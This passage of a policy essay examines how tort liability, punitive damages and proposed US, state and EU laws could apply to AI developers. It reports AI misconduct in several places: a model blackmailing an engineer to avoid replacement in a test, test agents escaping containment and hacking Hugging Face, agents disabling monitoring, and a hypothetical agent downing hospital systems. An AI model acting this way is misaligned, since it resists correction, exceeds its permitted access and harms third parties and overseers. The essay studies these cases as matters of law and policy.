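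Viscusi acknowledges that nobody knows whether fear of lawsuits caused this culture. GM's managers may instead have wanted to avoid blame or expense. Silence was also expensive for GM. Its 2014 recalls cost $4.1 billion, though they also covered other defects.

### What mock jurors did

Viscusi's *Corporate risk analysis* tested whether jurors punish companies for studying risks. In the experiment, 489 people eligible for jury service read different versions of a story about a car maker. The company could have prevented ten expected deaths by changing an electrical system, at a cost of $40 million, or $400 per vehicle. It did not, people died, and a court awarded their families $800,000 in compensation. Participants read standard instructions and decided whether to add punitive damages, and how much.

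In a follow-up experiment with 206 people, reported in *Punitive Damages*, Viscusi varied what the company had done with its analysis. The last two rows of the table come from this experiment.

| What the company did | Participants favouring punitive damages | Median award |
|---|---|---|
| No analysis | 85% | $1 million |
| Analysis valuing a life at $800,000 | About the same | $3.5 million |
| Analysis valuing a life at $3 million, as NHTSA then did | No lower | $10 million |
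| An engineer did an analysis, but the company ignored it | 89% | $3 million |
| Analysis, plus evidence that similar studies had improved safety | 76% | $1 million |

The company fared worst when it used the regulator's own value of life. Viscusi suggests that the $3 million figure anchored participants, who chose a larger sum to give the company a stronger incentive than it already had.

Most participants in these experiments wanted to punish the company that had done no analysis, though less heavily. But that company "thought there might be some risk," so the results do not show how jurors would treat a company that had never suspected any.

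The company's decision not to spend $4 million per life saved was right by the regulator's standard at the time, but wrong by the $9.1 million standard of 2013. Participants did not seem to weigh costs against benefits closely, though. When Viscusi told another group that saving a life would have cost only $1 million, 92 percent favoured punitive damages, and the median award was the same as in the $4 million version.

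MacCoun, in *The costs and benefits of letting juries punish corporations*, accepts the findings for the sake of argument but questions the explanation. Viscusi attributed them to hindsight bias, the tendency to think that an accident was more predictable than it was. MacCoun points out that every participant knew about the accident, and that Viscusi had no evidence that those who read about an analysis thought the accident more likely. Those participants may have believed that it is wrong to trade lives for money. If so, instructing jurors about hindsight would not help much.

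MacCoun also notes that experiments like these can reveal a bias but cannot measure its size in real trials. Viscusi's participants did not hear lawyers or deliberate with other jurors. Groups seem somewhat less prone to hindsight bias than individuals, but in other mock-jury experiments, deliberation made punitive awards larger and more erratic.

Judges, rather than juries, could set punitive damages. Viscusi's *Jurors, Judges, and the Mistreatment of Risk by the Courts* found that a sample of state judges made fewer errors about risk than jurors did. But Lempert's *Juries, Hindsight, and Punitive Damage Awards* criticised related experiments by Viscusi and Reid Hastie. According to MacCoun, Lempert argued that judges and jurors showed about the same hindsight bias once he allowed for differences in how the researchers had tested them.

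### Protecting repairs and reports

Federal Rule of Evidence 407 addresses the fear that repairing a hazard will look like an admission of fault. If the battery maker switches to the safer part after a fire, the victim of that fire can't use the change to prove negligence or a defect. The victim can still use it for other purposes, such as showing that the safer part was feasible if the maker denies that it was.

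The rule against using later repairs to prove liability does little to keep safety studies out of court. It covers only what the maker does after the injury, so it wouldn't exclude a memo written before it. Most federal courts apply the rule to the repair but not to the investigation that led to it. California doesn't apply its version to strict product liability claims. In *Ault v. International Harvester* (1974), its Supreme Court reasoned that a mass producer would not leave a product unimproved, and risk many more injuries and lawsuits, just to deprive one plaintiff of evidence.

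Some courts have protected internal safety studies from disclosure. In *Bredice v. Doctors Hospital* (1970), a federal court in Washington, D.C., refused to make a hospital give a plaintiff the minutes of meetings at which its staff had reviewed a patient's death. The court thought doctors would not criticise one another candidly if their comments could be used in a lawsuit. Lawyers call this protection the self-critical analysis privilege.

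Courts have mostly refused to extend the privilege for self-critical analysis to ordinary safety reviews. In *Dowling v. American Hawaiian Cruises* (1992), an injured seaman wanted the minutes of a ship's safety committee. A federal appeals court rejected the company's claim of privilege, partly because companies have other reasons to review safety before an accident, including avoiding lawsuits. Companies can't count on the privilege, so it has probably not prompted many studies.

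Many companies ask their lawyers to run sensitive investigations instead. Attorney-client privilege protects communications made to obtain legal advice, though not the underlying facts. This approach is more reliable, but it gives the lawyers a reason to restrict who sees the findings, and the engineers may need them most.

Congress gave hospitals firmer protection in the Patient Safety and Quality Improvement Act of 2005. A hospital can send reports and analyses of medical errors to a patient safety organisation, which looks for patterns across many hospitals. Plaintiffs generally can't obtain this material for a malpractice suit, but they can still get the patient's medical records and question witnesses. In 2019 the health department's inspector general reported that 59 percent of general acute-care hospitals worked with such an organisation, and that nearly all of those found it valuable.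 These figures don't measure whether hospitals study more errors because of the arrangement.

Aviation has had more success in attracting reports. Pilots, air traffic controllers and others send roughly 100,000 reports of mistakes and near misses a year to the Aviation Safety Reporting System. NASA runs the system and removes names before sharing the reports. The Federal Aviation Administration generally can't use a report to punish the person who sent it. It also waives the penalty for many inadvertent violations if the person reports them within ten days.

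This success is hard to credit to a legal privilege, because the main protections are anonymity and leniency from the regulator. Courts have disagreed about whether plaintiffs can obtain reports from airlines' own programmes. One federal court protected pilots' reports in litigation over a 1995 crash near Cali, Colombia, and another refused to do so after a 2006 crash in Lexington, Kentucky.

The best evidence comes from environmental audits, in which companies check their own compliance with pollution law. Oregon made such audits privileged in 1993, and many states passed similar laws or waived penalties for violations that companies reported and corrected. *Coerced Confessions* (Short and Toffel, 2008) studied which facilities reported their own violations to the Environmental Protection Agency. Facilities were more likely to report if they had immunity for the violations they disclosed,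 or if there had been recent enforcement activity. This suggests that both immunity and the prospect of getting caught encouraged disclosure.

### Would secrecy hide too much?

Viscusi proposes protecting a company's analysis of a safety feature if it follows federal methods and uses the Department of Transportation's value of life. If the feature fails the cost-benefit test, the company could show the jury its analysis but the plaintiff could not. If the feature passes and the company still leaves it out, the analysis would have no protection.

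This is better than a blanket privilege because it would not have protected a company that valued lives as low as Ford did. But it would reward companies for underestimating the danger. At $9.1 million per life, a $100 million recall is worthwhile if it prevents 13 deaths, but not if it prevents ten. If GM had predicted ten deaths in 2007, victims could not have used its analysis against it, even though the true number was far higher. Viscusi suggests that companies could file their analyses with the department for approval, which would help if its staff had time to check the assumptions.

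Lawsuits have also revealed dangers that companies kept quiet. In the 1970s, litigation uncovered letters from the 1930s in which asbestos executives discussed suppressing information about lung disease. The defect in GM's ignition switch became public largely because the parents of Brooke Melton, who died in a Chevrolet Cobalt in 2010, sued the company. An engineer working for their lawyer discovered that GM had changed the switch without changing its part number. A strong privilege for internal investigations might have kept other such evidence from plaintiffs.

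A manufacturer that should have tested a product but didn't could be negligent for that failure. In *Borel v. Fibreboard* (1973), a federal appeals court upheld a verdict for a worker who had developed asbestos disease. The court held that manufacturers must have an expert's knowledge of their products, which includes a duty to test them. But it is hard to prove what a missing test would have found. A plaintiff with no test results must pay experts to reconstruct them, and the manufacturer can argue that the test would not have revealed the danger.

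### AI test results and logs

AI developers depend on testing even more than car makers do. They train a model instead of designing each part of it, so they often learn how it behaves only by trying it. In May 2025 Anthropic reported that it had tested its model Claude Opus 4 in a contrived scenario in which the model learned that it would be replaced and that the engineer responsible was having an affair. In one version, the model tried to blackmail the engineer in 84 percent of runs. If a model did this to a real person, the victim could use the developer's own public report to show that the developer knew it was possible.

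Developers also collect data on how people use their models. In October 2025 OpenAI estimated that 0.15 percent of ChatGPT's weekly users had conversations with explicit signs of suicidal planning or intent. ChatGPT had about 800 million weekly users, so that was more than a million people. OpenAI can use the estimate to check whether changes to its models are helping, but a plaintiff could also use it to show that the company knew how common the problem was.

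A lawsuit filed in August 2025 already uses records from a safety system as evidence against the developer. The parents of Adam Raine, a 16-year-old who killed himself after long conversations with ChatGPT, allege that OpenAI's software flagged 377 of his messages for self-harm and that the company did not intervene. OpenAI denies responsibility for his death. A developer that had never monitored conversations would have no such records, though the parents could argue that failing to monitor was negligent.

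Developers can't assume that their logs will stay private. In January 2026 a federal judge in New York upheld an order requiring OpenAI to hand over 20 million ChatGPT conversations, with identifying details removed, in a copyright case. Existing privileges protect little. Rule 407 might cover retraining a model after an accident, but it would not cover earlier tests. The laws for hospitals and aviation do not apply to AI developers generally, and the 2015 law on cyber threats protects only a narrow kind of information.

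Hindsight is a particular problem for AI developers because they run so many tests. Suppose a developer runs 100,000 tests, records 400 failures and fixes the 50 that look most dangerous. If one of the other 350 resembles a later accident, a jury may see it as an obvious warning that the developer ignored. Deleting the record would be worse for safety, and it would be illegal if the developer expected a lawsuit.

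A developer might do better to keep a record of why it fixed some failures before others. Viscusi's mock jurors were more lenient towards a company's analysis when they heard that similar studies had made its cars safer.

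## Proposals to add liability for AI developers

People who sue AI developers in the United States mostly rely on general tort and consumer protection law. OpenAI alone faces a dozen lawsuits over deaths, mental distress and other harms, according to Axios' *Making companies liable could rein in runaway AI* (2026). Gabriel Weil, a law professor at the University of Houston, thinks this body of law gives developers too little reason to prevent a catastrophe.

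In *Tort Law as a Tool for Mitigating Catastrophic Risk from Artificial Intelligence* (2024), Weil proposes making developers strictly liable for harm from dangerous AI systems. After a small accident, Weil would also let courts add punitive damages for the much larger disaster that the same system might have caused.

### What negligence leaves out

To prove negligence, a plaintiff has to identify a reasonable precaution that would have prevented the harm. Weil expects this to be extremely difficult with advanced AI, because developers cannot fully predict or control how their systems behave.

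Suppose a company builds an AI agent, a system that carries out tasks largely on its own, and runs every standard test on it. The agent later shuts down a hospital's computers while trying to free up storage space. If no known test would have revealed this behaviour, the hospital will struggle to show that the company was careless. Not releasing the agent would have prevented the accident, but Weil notes that current law does not count this as a reasonable precaution.

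If the agent will earn the company $5 million and do $8 million of expected harm to outsiders despite reasonable care, strict liability gives the company a reason to hold it back, but negligence law does not.

Proving carelessness may sometimes be easier than Weil suggests. Anat Lior, a law professor at Drexel University, told Axios that if a self-driving car runs a red light, a court can reasonably infer fault without examining the software. But this inference works best when everyone agrees on what the machine should have done.

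### Treating AI like explosives

Courts already apply strict liability to "abnormally dangerous" activities such as blasting. A builder who uses dynamite pays for a neighbour's cracked walls even if the crew set the charge carefully. To count as abnormally dangerous, an activity must be uncommon and carry a high and foreseeable risk of physical harm even when everyone is careful.

Weil argues that courts could extend this doctrine to training and deploying AI systems with unpredictable and uncontrollable properties. Porcaro (2026) makes a similar case in *Advanced AI Is Ultrahazardous. Let's Treat It That Way*, arguing that developers cannot fully remove the risk that advanced AI poses to digital infrastructure.

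The doctrine fits AI imperfectly. It covers physical harm, so it might apply if an AI agent disabled a hospital's ventilators but not if it only copied the hospital's files. More than a billion people use AI, so it is hard to call uncommon, although very few companies train the most advanced models. Some courts also consider an activity's value to the community. Ryan Calo, a law professor at the University of Washington, told Axios that courts are unlikely to impose strict liability on AI makers if they regard AI as socially useful.

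A legislature could avoid these difficulties by passing a statute. It could also announce the rule in advance, whereas a court has to wait until someone is harmed and sues. The first case might take years, and developers could release several generations of models before it ended.

### Damages for a catastrophe that has not happened

Strict liability alone does little about disasters that would bankrupt the developer or leave no court to award damages. Weil proposes making developers pay for these risks earlier, when one of their systems causes an accident that a court can handle.

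The punitive damages Weil proposes resemble the multiplier for the maker of defective bolts. However, the bolt maker has caused the accidents it pays extra for, whereas an AI developer would pay for a catastrophe that has not happened and probably never will.

Let q be the chance that a system causes a catastrophe too large for any court to compensate, L the loss from that catastrophe, and p the chance of a related accident that a court can compensate. In its simplest form, the formula for the punitive damages D in each such accident is

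D = qL / p

The developer then expects to pay pD, which equals qL, the expected loss from the catastrophe.

If a system has a one-in-a-million chance of causing a $10 trillion loss, the expected loss is $10 million. If there is also a one-in-100 chance of a related accident for which a court can award compensation, punitive damages would have to be $1 billion per accident for expected punitive damages to equal that expected loss.

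Suppose the smaller accident would do $20 million of damage, and a $3 million safeguard would halve the chance of both the accident and the catastrophe. With compensatory damages alone, the safeguard reduces the developer's expected liability by only $100,000, so the developer doesn't buy it. The table shows what happens when punitive damages are available and the court's estimate of the catastrophe is right, ten times too low or ten times too high.

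| Court's estimate of the chance of catastrophe | Punitive damages per accident | Developer's expected saving from the safeguard | Does the developer buy it? |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 in 10 million (too low) | $100 million | $600,000 | No |
| 1 in 1 million (correct) | $1 billion | $5.1 million | Yes |
| 1 in 100,000 (too high) | $10 billion | $50.1 million | Yes |

The high estimate leads to the right decision about this safeguard, but the developer would also pay $50 million for a precaution that is worth only $5.1 million to society. The developer's total expected liability would be about $100 million, while the system's expected harm is $10.2 million, so it might abandon a system that would have earned $50 million and been well worth the risk.

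The sums are much larger for extinction. At $9.1 million per life, the figure the Department of Transportation was using in Viscusi's study, a one-in-a-million chance of killing all 8 billion people is an expected loss of about $73 billion. The punitive damages for each related accident would be $7.3 trillion, which no AI developer could pay.

### Suppressing the warning accidents

The formula assumes that precautions against the smaller accident also reduce catastrophic risk. Weil would allow punitive damages only to the extent that this is true. He measures the connection as an elasticity, roughly the percentage by which catastrophic risk falls when precautions cut the risk of the smaller accident by 1 percent.

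For example, better containment might prevent an agent from breaking into another company's computers and also make a more capable agent less likely to escape human control. The elasticity would be high, so the developer would owe large punitive damages for a break-in. If a chatbot gives somebody bad tax advice, fixing the problem probably does nothing to prevent a catastrophe, so the customer would receive only compensation.

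If several kinds of accident are related to the same catastrophe, the expected punitive damages from all of them should add up to qL. Otherwise the developer would pay for the same risk more than once. Accidents with a higher elasticity would account for more of the total.

The main danger is that developers will try to prevent lawsuits rather than the catastrophe. In the example, suppose the developer could buy a filter that stops its agents from attacking companies likely to sue but leaves the chance of catastrophe unchanged. If punitive damages stay at $1 billion, a filter that halves the number of compensable accidents saves the developer the same $5.1 million as the real safeguard. The filter's benefit to society is only $100,000, and the developer would have fewer accidents from which to learn about the risk of catastrophe.

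In principle, a court could correct for this. Once the filter has halved p, the formula gives damages of $2 billion per accident, so the developer still expects to pay $10 million for the catastrophic risk and the filter saves it only $100,000. But the court would have to know how the filter affected each risk. Weil acknowledges the problem and wants the formula to give heavy weight to elasticity, but courts would still have to measure it.

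He also concedes that the scheme would work poorly if developers expected few warning accidents. An AI system that behaved well until it was powerful enough to resist human control would lead to no lawsuits before then. Even if such a system had a one-in-100,000 chance of a related accident, the punitive damages in the original example would have to be $1 trillion. A developer that expects to go bankrupt long before paying that much has little reason to care whether the figure is $1 trillion or $10 billion.

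### Can a court estimate the risk?

No one has enough experience with AI catastrophes to say whether a particular system had a one-in-a-million or a one-in-1,000 chance of causing one. Estimates from a plaintiff's expert and a developer's expert could easily differ by much more than the factor of ten in the table.

Only the ratio between the two probabilities affects the result, so the court doesn't need to estimate each one. The example implies one catastrophe for every 10,000 related accidents, so each accident's share of the $10 trillion is $1 billion. Evidence from the accident, such as how far the agent got and what stopped it, may make this ratio easier to discuss, but estimating it is still mostly guesswork.

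Supporters can reply that awarding only compensation also relies on an estimate of the catastrophic risk. That estimate is zero, which is probably worse than an expert's rough guess. Random errors also matter less than one might expect, because if some juries award too much and others too little, a developer that can pay every award will respond to the average.

A consistent bias would be more damaging, and it seems likely, because Viscusi's mock jurors appeared to anchor on larger figures. Jurors who hear $10 trillion mentioned in court could do the same. A legislature could reduce the problem by having judges or an expert agency set the damages, or by charging developers before any accident, as Viscusi and Zeckhauser's tax would charge oil drillers.

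### Constitutional limits

Existing law would block most of these awards. Punitive damages generally require malice or recklessness, so a careful developer would owe none. Weil also acknowledges that no precedent bases punitive damages on harm that never occurred. He believes courts have the power to remove both obstacles but that legislatures are more likely to do so.

The US Constitution is another obstacle. In *State Farm v. Campbell* (2003), the Supreme Court overturned an award of $145 million in punitive damages on top of $1 million in compensation, and said that few punitive awards of more than nine times the compensation would be constitutional. In the worked example, the punitive damages are 50 times the compensation.

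*Philip Morris v. Williams* (2007) is an even greater problem for Weil. The Court held that a jury may not use punitive damages to punish a defendant for harming people who are not part of the case. Almost all the harm in Weil's formula would fall on such people.

Defenders of the proposal could cite *TXO Production v. Alliance Resources* (1993), in which the Supreme Court upheld $10 million in punitive damages for an actual loss of $19,000, considering the much larger loss that the defendant's scheme might have caused. But most of that potential loss would have fallen on the other party to the lawsuit, not on people outside it.

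A statute that set out the formula would at least give developers fair notice, and ensuring fair notice is one reason for the constitutional limits. If courts still rejected the statute, a legislature could collect the same amount as a tax on dangerous systems. A tax would also avoid giving one accident victim $1 billion for a risk that everyone faced.

### Developers who cannot pay

A large developer might be able to pay $1 billion, but a start-up with $50 million could not. In the worked example, the start-up's expected liability would be 1 percent of $50 million, or $500,000, instead of $10.2 million. Strict liability could therefore favour small developers with little to lose over established ones, unless the law also required developers to prove that they could pay.

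Weil suggests that legislatures require developers to carry liability insurance for training and deploying advanced systems, with more coverage for systems with more dangerous capabilities. A developer that thinks its system is safe would have to convince an insurer, which would lose money if that judgment were wrong. This would restrain developers who underestimate the risk and those who don't expect smaller accidents before a catastrophe.

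Insurers probably would not sell enough cover. W. R. Berkley and other American insurers asked regulators in 2025 to let them exclude AI claims from some business policies. Insurers have little data on AI accidents, as they had little on the swine flu vaccine in 1976. California forbids insurance for punitive damages, so a state that adopted Weil's plan might have to change its insurance law too.

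If no insurer would cover a system, an insurance requirement would ban it. That might be sensible if insurers had examined the system and found it too dangerous, but less so if they had refused to consider a new kind of risk.

### Open-weight models

The developer of an open-weight model publishes its trained parameters, so other people can run the model on their own computers, change it, and remove its safeguards. The developer cannot monitor what they do or take the model back.

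Under strict liability, a developer might have to pay for harm from copies that strangers have altered. It could respond by not publishing its models, which would deprive security firms and independent researchers of a useful tool. *美國參議員推AI Agent責任法案 防範惡意自動化攻擊* (葉, 2026) reports that more than 70 companies, including Google, Microsoft and Nvidia, have urged policymakers not to ban open-weight models, arguing that the models strengthen defences and increase transparency.

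Nobody can recall an open-weight model after its release, so the developer ought to consider the harm beforehand. This is also an argument for liability. Liability need not cover every later misuse. A legislature could make developers liable only for foreseeable changes to the model, or divide the loss between developers and the companies that host or deploy it. Lior thinks those companies may deserve a share of the loss when their choices contribute to the harm.

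American liability would have less effect on foreign developers than on American ones. 葉 reports that Mindgard, a British security firm, got Kimi K3, a model from the Chinese company Moonshot AI, to produce information about biological weapons and other dangerous subjects. An American victim might win a judgment against Moonshot but be unable to collect it. If American developers stopped publishing their models while Chinese developers continued, users could switch to the Chinese models, whose makers have less to fear from lawsuits.

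### Is negligence enough?

Calo believes negligence law can still push AI companies towards better testing and controls, as it has in computer security. Standards of reasonable care are only beginning to emerge, but that will change as developers learn from accidents. For example, a precaution that seemed optional may become an obvious requirement after the first serious break-in.

Negligence also has an advantage when developers cannot pay damages in full. Like the landowner with only $150,000, a start-up may buy a safeguard under negligence that it would skip under strict liability.

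This assumes that a court would find the developer negligent for omitting the safeguard. Negligence liability works better for known precautions, such as disconnecting a test system from the internet. Strict liability is more useful for decisions a court can hardly judge, such as whether to train a more capable model at all, provided the developer has enough money to be worth suing.

Strict liability can also discourage valuable work. An AI system that speeds up drug discovery benefits patients who never pay the developer, which puts the developer in a similar position to the landowner who burns brush. This objection is weaker for more dangerous systems, so it counts more against strict liability for all AI than against a rule for the few systems that might cause a catastrophe.

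### Bills in Congress

The Trump administration supports liability, but mostly under existing laws. Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent told Congress that AI's creators should be "liable for what they build and generate" (Stanciuc, 2026, *Trump’s AI liability push leaves rogue-agent blame unclear*). Eastland (2026) reports in *Trump’s AI Liability Push Opens Blame Game for Models Gone Rogue* that legal experts doubt current cybersecurity and product liability laws are strong enough. They also point out that few precedents show how to divide responsibility between a model's developer and its user.

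The main federal hacking law, the Computer Fraud and Abuse Act, requires proof of intent, which is hard to establish when an AI agent breaks into a computer without anyone telling it to. Stanciuc reports Weil's warning that agents could do things that would be crimes if a human did them, "and yet no one could be liable under current law." A victim could still sue for negligence, but would need to prove that somebody had been careless.

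Members of Congress have proposed several ways to close this gap.

| Proposal | When a developer would be liable | Status |
|---|---|---|
| CLAIM Act (Trahan) | When its AI causes harm, even if it took reasonable care | Discussion draft, October 2026 |
| AI Agent Accountability Act (Hawley and Murphy) | When it fails to take reasonable steps against hacking by an agent that it knew, or should have known, could hack | Introduced, autumn 2026 |
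| AI LEAD Act (Durbin and Hawley) | When its AI causes harm through defective design, inadequate warnings or similar faults | Introduced, September 2025 |
| Trump America AI Act (Blackburn) | When it breaches a duty to prevent foreseeable harm | Discussion draft, March 2026 |

Representative Lori Trahan, a Massachusetts Democrat, wrote the proposal closest to Weil's strict liability, the Clear Liability for Artificial Intelligence Misconduct Act (announcement of October 7, published by Targeted News Service). Wu (2026), in *Democrat rolls out AI liability proposal*, reports that the act would make it easier for third parties to sue developers. Third parties need this help more than customers do because they never agreed to use the AI and could not negotiate over the risk.

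Trahan serves on the House committee that handles much of the technology legislation, but a discussion draft invites comment and is not yet a bill. On the same day, the senior Democrat on the Senate Commerce Committee released a separate framework for catastrophic AI risks, according to Law360's *House, Senate Dems Pitch Plans To Clamp Down On AI Harms*.

The Senate effort has support from both parties. Josh Hawley, a Missouri Republican, announced plans for his bill on September 29 and held a hearing on AI agents the next day. The plan would make companies liable for reckless design and users liable for reckless deployment, according to Roll Call's *Senators debate liability for ‘rogue’ AI agents* (2026). Graham (2026) reported on October 1 that Hawley and Chris Murphy, a Connecticut Democrat, had introduced the bill, in *AI firms should be held liable for their models’ actions, lawmakers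 say*.

The bill seems stricter on developers than Hawley's talk of recklessness implies. According to 葉, developers would be liable if they failed to take reasonable precautions and should have known that their agent could hack. This standard is close to ordinary negligence. Operators would be liable only if they knew that their agent would recklessly cause damage. The bill would let federal and state attorneys general bring cases, and Murphy said that executives could go to prison.

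The bill amends the hacking law, so it would not cover an agent that causes a catastrophe without hacking. It also would not make a careful developer liable for the risk that remains despite its precautions. Paul Ohm, a law professor at Georgetown University, told the hearing that state tort law is flexible enough to handle many AI cases, but he also urged Congress to adopt strict liability. Most of the subcommittee's other Republicans were more worried about falling behind China.

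The AI LEAD Act, which Hawley introduced in 2025 with Dick Durbin, an Illinois Democrat, is broader. It would treat AI systems as products and let the US attorney general, state attorneys general and private plaintiffs sue, according to a Senate Judiciary Committee summary. Users and their families would benefit most, because the bill would settle whether product liability law applies to AI. But Reason's *Josh Hawley and Democrat Allies Target AI* (2025) notes that one ground for liability is a developer's failure to take reasonable care. Plaintiffs suing on that ground would still have to prove carelessness.

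A draft bill from Senator Marsha Blackburn, a Tennessee Republican, would impose a duty of care on AI developers and the businesses that deploy their systems. It would override some state AI laws but let states give people greater protection, according to Barnes & Thornburg's *Proposed Senate Bill Could Bring Sweeping Changes to AI Liability* (2026). Other bills would reduce developers' liability.

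### Model bills for the states

States can change their tort law without waiting for Congress. A 2025 bill in Rhode Island would have made developers strictly liable for certain injuries to people who were not using the AI, but it did not pass that year.

In July 2026 the Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit that campaigns on risks from advanced AI, published two model bills for state legislators to adapt. One of them, *AI Responsibility for Catastrophic Harm Act* (Tsalidis 2026), would make developers strictly liable for catastrophic harm from the most advanced AI models, known as frontier models. The bill classifies their work as an ultra-hazardous activity, so plaintiffs would not have to persuade a judge to treat AI like explosives.

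A rule limited to catastrophes is the reverse of Weil's approach, under which developers pay after accidents small enough for them to survive financially. A developer whose system causes a catastrophe may be unable to pay for most of the harm. Unless the law also required insurance, strict liability would then mainly help victims share whatever money the developer had left.

The other model bill, the Future of Life Institute's *Frontier AI Products Liability Act* (2026), would apply product liability law to frontier AI and list factors for courts to use in deciding whether a model is defective. It treats the developer as the manufacturer unless someone else alters the model substantially and unforeseeably. This is one answer to the problem of open-weight models, although removing a model's safeguards is now so common that courts might consider it foreseeable.

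According to a summary from the Future of Life Institute (2026), the bill would void contracts that shift a frontier developer's liability to other businesses. A victim could recover the full amount from any one of the developer, distributor and deployer, who would then divide the cost according to their contributions. A developer could not argue that the model "acted on its own," a defence that California already bars under a law passed in 2025.

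### California's suit against OpenAI

In July 2026 OpenAI was testing the hacking abilities of experimental models when its agents escaped the test environment and broke into Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. About 700 agents attacked over roughly two and a half days, using stolen credentials and a previously unknown software flaw. Hugging Face said they accessed five customer datasets, apparently while looking for answers to the test.

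On November 16 California's attorney general, Rob Bonta, sued OpenAI in state court in San Francisco. He alleges violations of the state's Unfair Competition Law and public nuisance, a claim cities have also brought against oil companies. His *Complaint for Abatement, Injunction, Civil Penalties, and Other Equitable Relief* calls the attack "entirely foreseeable" because, it alleges, OpenAI knowingly tested dangerous models in a flawed environment without proper oversight. It also alleges that OpenAI missed earlier signs of the escape and learned of the attack only when Hugging Face told it.

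*California sues OpenAI, seeking court-ordered changes after the Hugging Face hack* (Boone, 2026) reports an OpenAI spokesperson's reply that the suit singles out one company over a problem every major AI lab has identified. He said OpenAI had strengthened its safeguards and published detailed reports on the incident. Other developers' problems are a weak defence if OpenAI could have prevented this attack at reasonable cost. OpenAI has since introduced more isolated test environments, tighter limits on internet access and additional monitoring, which the state can cite as obvious precautions to have taken earlier.

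The case therefore gives some support to the view that courts can handle AI accidents by asking whether the developer was careful. It is much less like Weil's example of an accident that no known precaution would have prevented.

California wants a court to order safer practices and make OpenAI give up any profits from the alleged violations, but it is not seeking compensation for Hugging Face or its customers. Xinhua's *California sues OpenAI over alleged cybersecurity failures* (2026) reports that the state also wants a civil penalty of $2,500 for each violation by each of the two defendants. According to the state, OpenAI told investigators of more than 80 incidents in which it had lost control of agents, but had publicly disclosed only 27.

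If the court counted 80 violations by each defendant, the penalties would be only $400,000. But it could count misleading statements to the public. In a case over pelvic implants, California courts imposed about $302 million in penalties on Johnson & Johnson by counting its deceptive communications separately. For a company as large as OpenAI, a court order restricting how it tests models could still matter more than the penalties.

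The state also relies on OpenAI's own research. Boone reports that Bonta cites the company's disclosure that its internal agents had disabled monitoring, and a later report that more capable models are harder to supervise. Car makers faced the same difficulty with their safety studies. If such publications help the state win, other developers may publish less about their failures. But OpenAI would have been worse off if the state had proved that it hid all 80 incidents, so the case also gives developers a reason not to disclose selectively.

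By August, more than a dozen state attorneys general had asked OpenAI to preserve documents about the break-in, according to Axios, so other states may sue too. California's case is at an early stage, and courts will probably take years to decide whether dangerous AI testing can be a public nuisance.

### The European Union's new directive

The European Union has gone further than the United States by rewriting its product liability law for software. Its new Product Liability Directive expressly treats software, including AI, as a product and makes manufacturers liable for defects without proof of fault. It applies to products put on the market after December 9, 2026.

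The directive mainly helps individuals. They can claim for death, injury, medically recognised psychological harm, damage to personal property, and loss of data they don't use for work. Businesses cannot use it to recover their own losses, so a European company in Hugging Face's position would have to rely on national law. The directive also doesn't cover free open-source software that people develop or supply outside a commercial activity.

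A claimant must still prove that the product was defective and caused the harm, but the directive makes this easier. A court can order the manufacturer to disclose relevant evidence, and must presume a defect if the manufacturer refuses. The court can also presume a defect or causation if technical complexity makes it excessively difficult to prove and the claimant shows that it is likely. These rules would help people harmed by an AI system that even its developer doesn't fully understand.

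For catastrophic risk, the directive is much weaker than Weil's proposal. It provides compensation but no punitive damages, so a developer pays nothing for a larger disaster that it narrowly avoided. It also does not require developers to carry insurance.

Manufacturers also keep a defence for defects that nobody could have discovered with the scientific knowledge available while the product was under their control. An AI developer could use this defence when its system fails in a way that no existing test would have revealed, and Weil most wants developers to pay in such cases. Individual countries may remove the defence for certain products if they show that this is proportionate and in the public interest.

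## Proposals to remove liability for AI developers and safety researchers

In February 2026 Bill Cunningham, a Democratic state senator in Illinois, introduced a bill that would make AI developers immune from liability for catastrophes caused by their most advanced models, unless they caused the catastrophe intentionally or recklessly. OpenAI supported the bill. The Future of Life Institute's model act would instead make developers strictly liable for such catastrophes.

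Other proposals would protect developers who publish information about their models or let outsiders check those models. Immunity can make people safer when fear of lawsuits discourages a useful precaution, such as landowners burning off brush. Most of these proposals don't identify one. The strongest candidates for protection are outside researchers who test AI models for dangers, and they mostly fear that the AI companies will sue them or close their accounts.

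### Immunity for the largest disasters

The Illinois General Assembly's *Artificial Intelligence Safety Act* (2026) covers "critical harms", meaning at least 100 deaths or serious injuries, or at least $1 billion of property damage. The harm must involve a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon, or an AI model that acts without meaningful human intervention and does something that would be a crime if a person did it. An attack like the one on Hugging Face would qualify if it did enough damage.

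The bill would protect any developer that has trained a model using more than 10^26 computing operations or $100 million worth of computing. In return, the developer would have to publish a safety protocol, follow it until the model's release, and then publish a summary of its safety tests.

These conditions are easy to meet. The protocol must describe how the developer tests for dangers and responds to them, but the bill sets no minimum standard for either. The developer must disclose whether it uses outside testers, but it does not have to use them. It can also redact trade secrets and "proprietary information." If it stopped following its protocol the day after release, it would apparently keep its immunity unless a court considered this reckless.

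Many developers could qualify without doing anything new, because the bill accepts compliance with another state's similar rules and California already requires large developers to publish a safety framework. A developer with a suitable protocol could also qualify by agreeing to the European Union's safety requirements or by letting a federal agency test its models. Federal testing could be valuable, but developers could avoid it by choosing another route.

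Under the bill, a developer that negligently omitted a worthwhile safeguard would not be liable for the resulting critical harm unless the omission was reckless. The developer would therefore have much less reason to adopt the safeguard.

Under the threshold, a developer that negligently caused $900 million of property damage would owe all of it, but one that negligently caused $1.1 billion would owe nothing. Judgment-proof developers already have too little reason to prevent the largest losses, and the bill would extend this problem to developers that could pay.

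The bill does not clearly encourage any particular safety measure. Fear of lawsuits might discourage a company from publishing its test results, since plaintiffs could use them as evidence. But a legislature could restrict the use of published results in court without also excusing the developer's negligence. The bill also offers victims nothing in place of a lawsuit, whereas Congress created a compensation programme when it protected vaccine makers in 1986.

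Scott Wisor, policy director of the Secure AI Project, told WIRED that 90 percent of Illinois residents his group polled opposed exempting AI companies from liability, according to Capitol Fax's *It's just a bill* (2026). Because the group opposes the bill, SB3444, its poll is weak evidence of what people think of the bill's details, especially if the question didn't mention the conditions. But Wisor's prediction that the bill had little chance of passing was sound. The Illinois General Assembly's bill record, *SB3444* (2026), shows that the Senate extended the bill's deadline several times and then sent it back to the Assignments Committee on May 22.

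Illinois instead enacted the Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act, which requires annual third-party audits of large-model developers with annual revenue above $500 million. Developers must give auditors the material they need, and auditors must report any significant failure to comply. OpenAI and Anthropic both supported the act, according to the Daily Herald. It provides a stronger outside check than Cunningham's bill offered, and Illinois residents keep their right to sue.

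### Lummis's RISE Act

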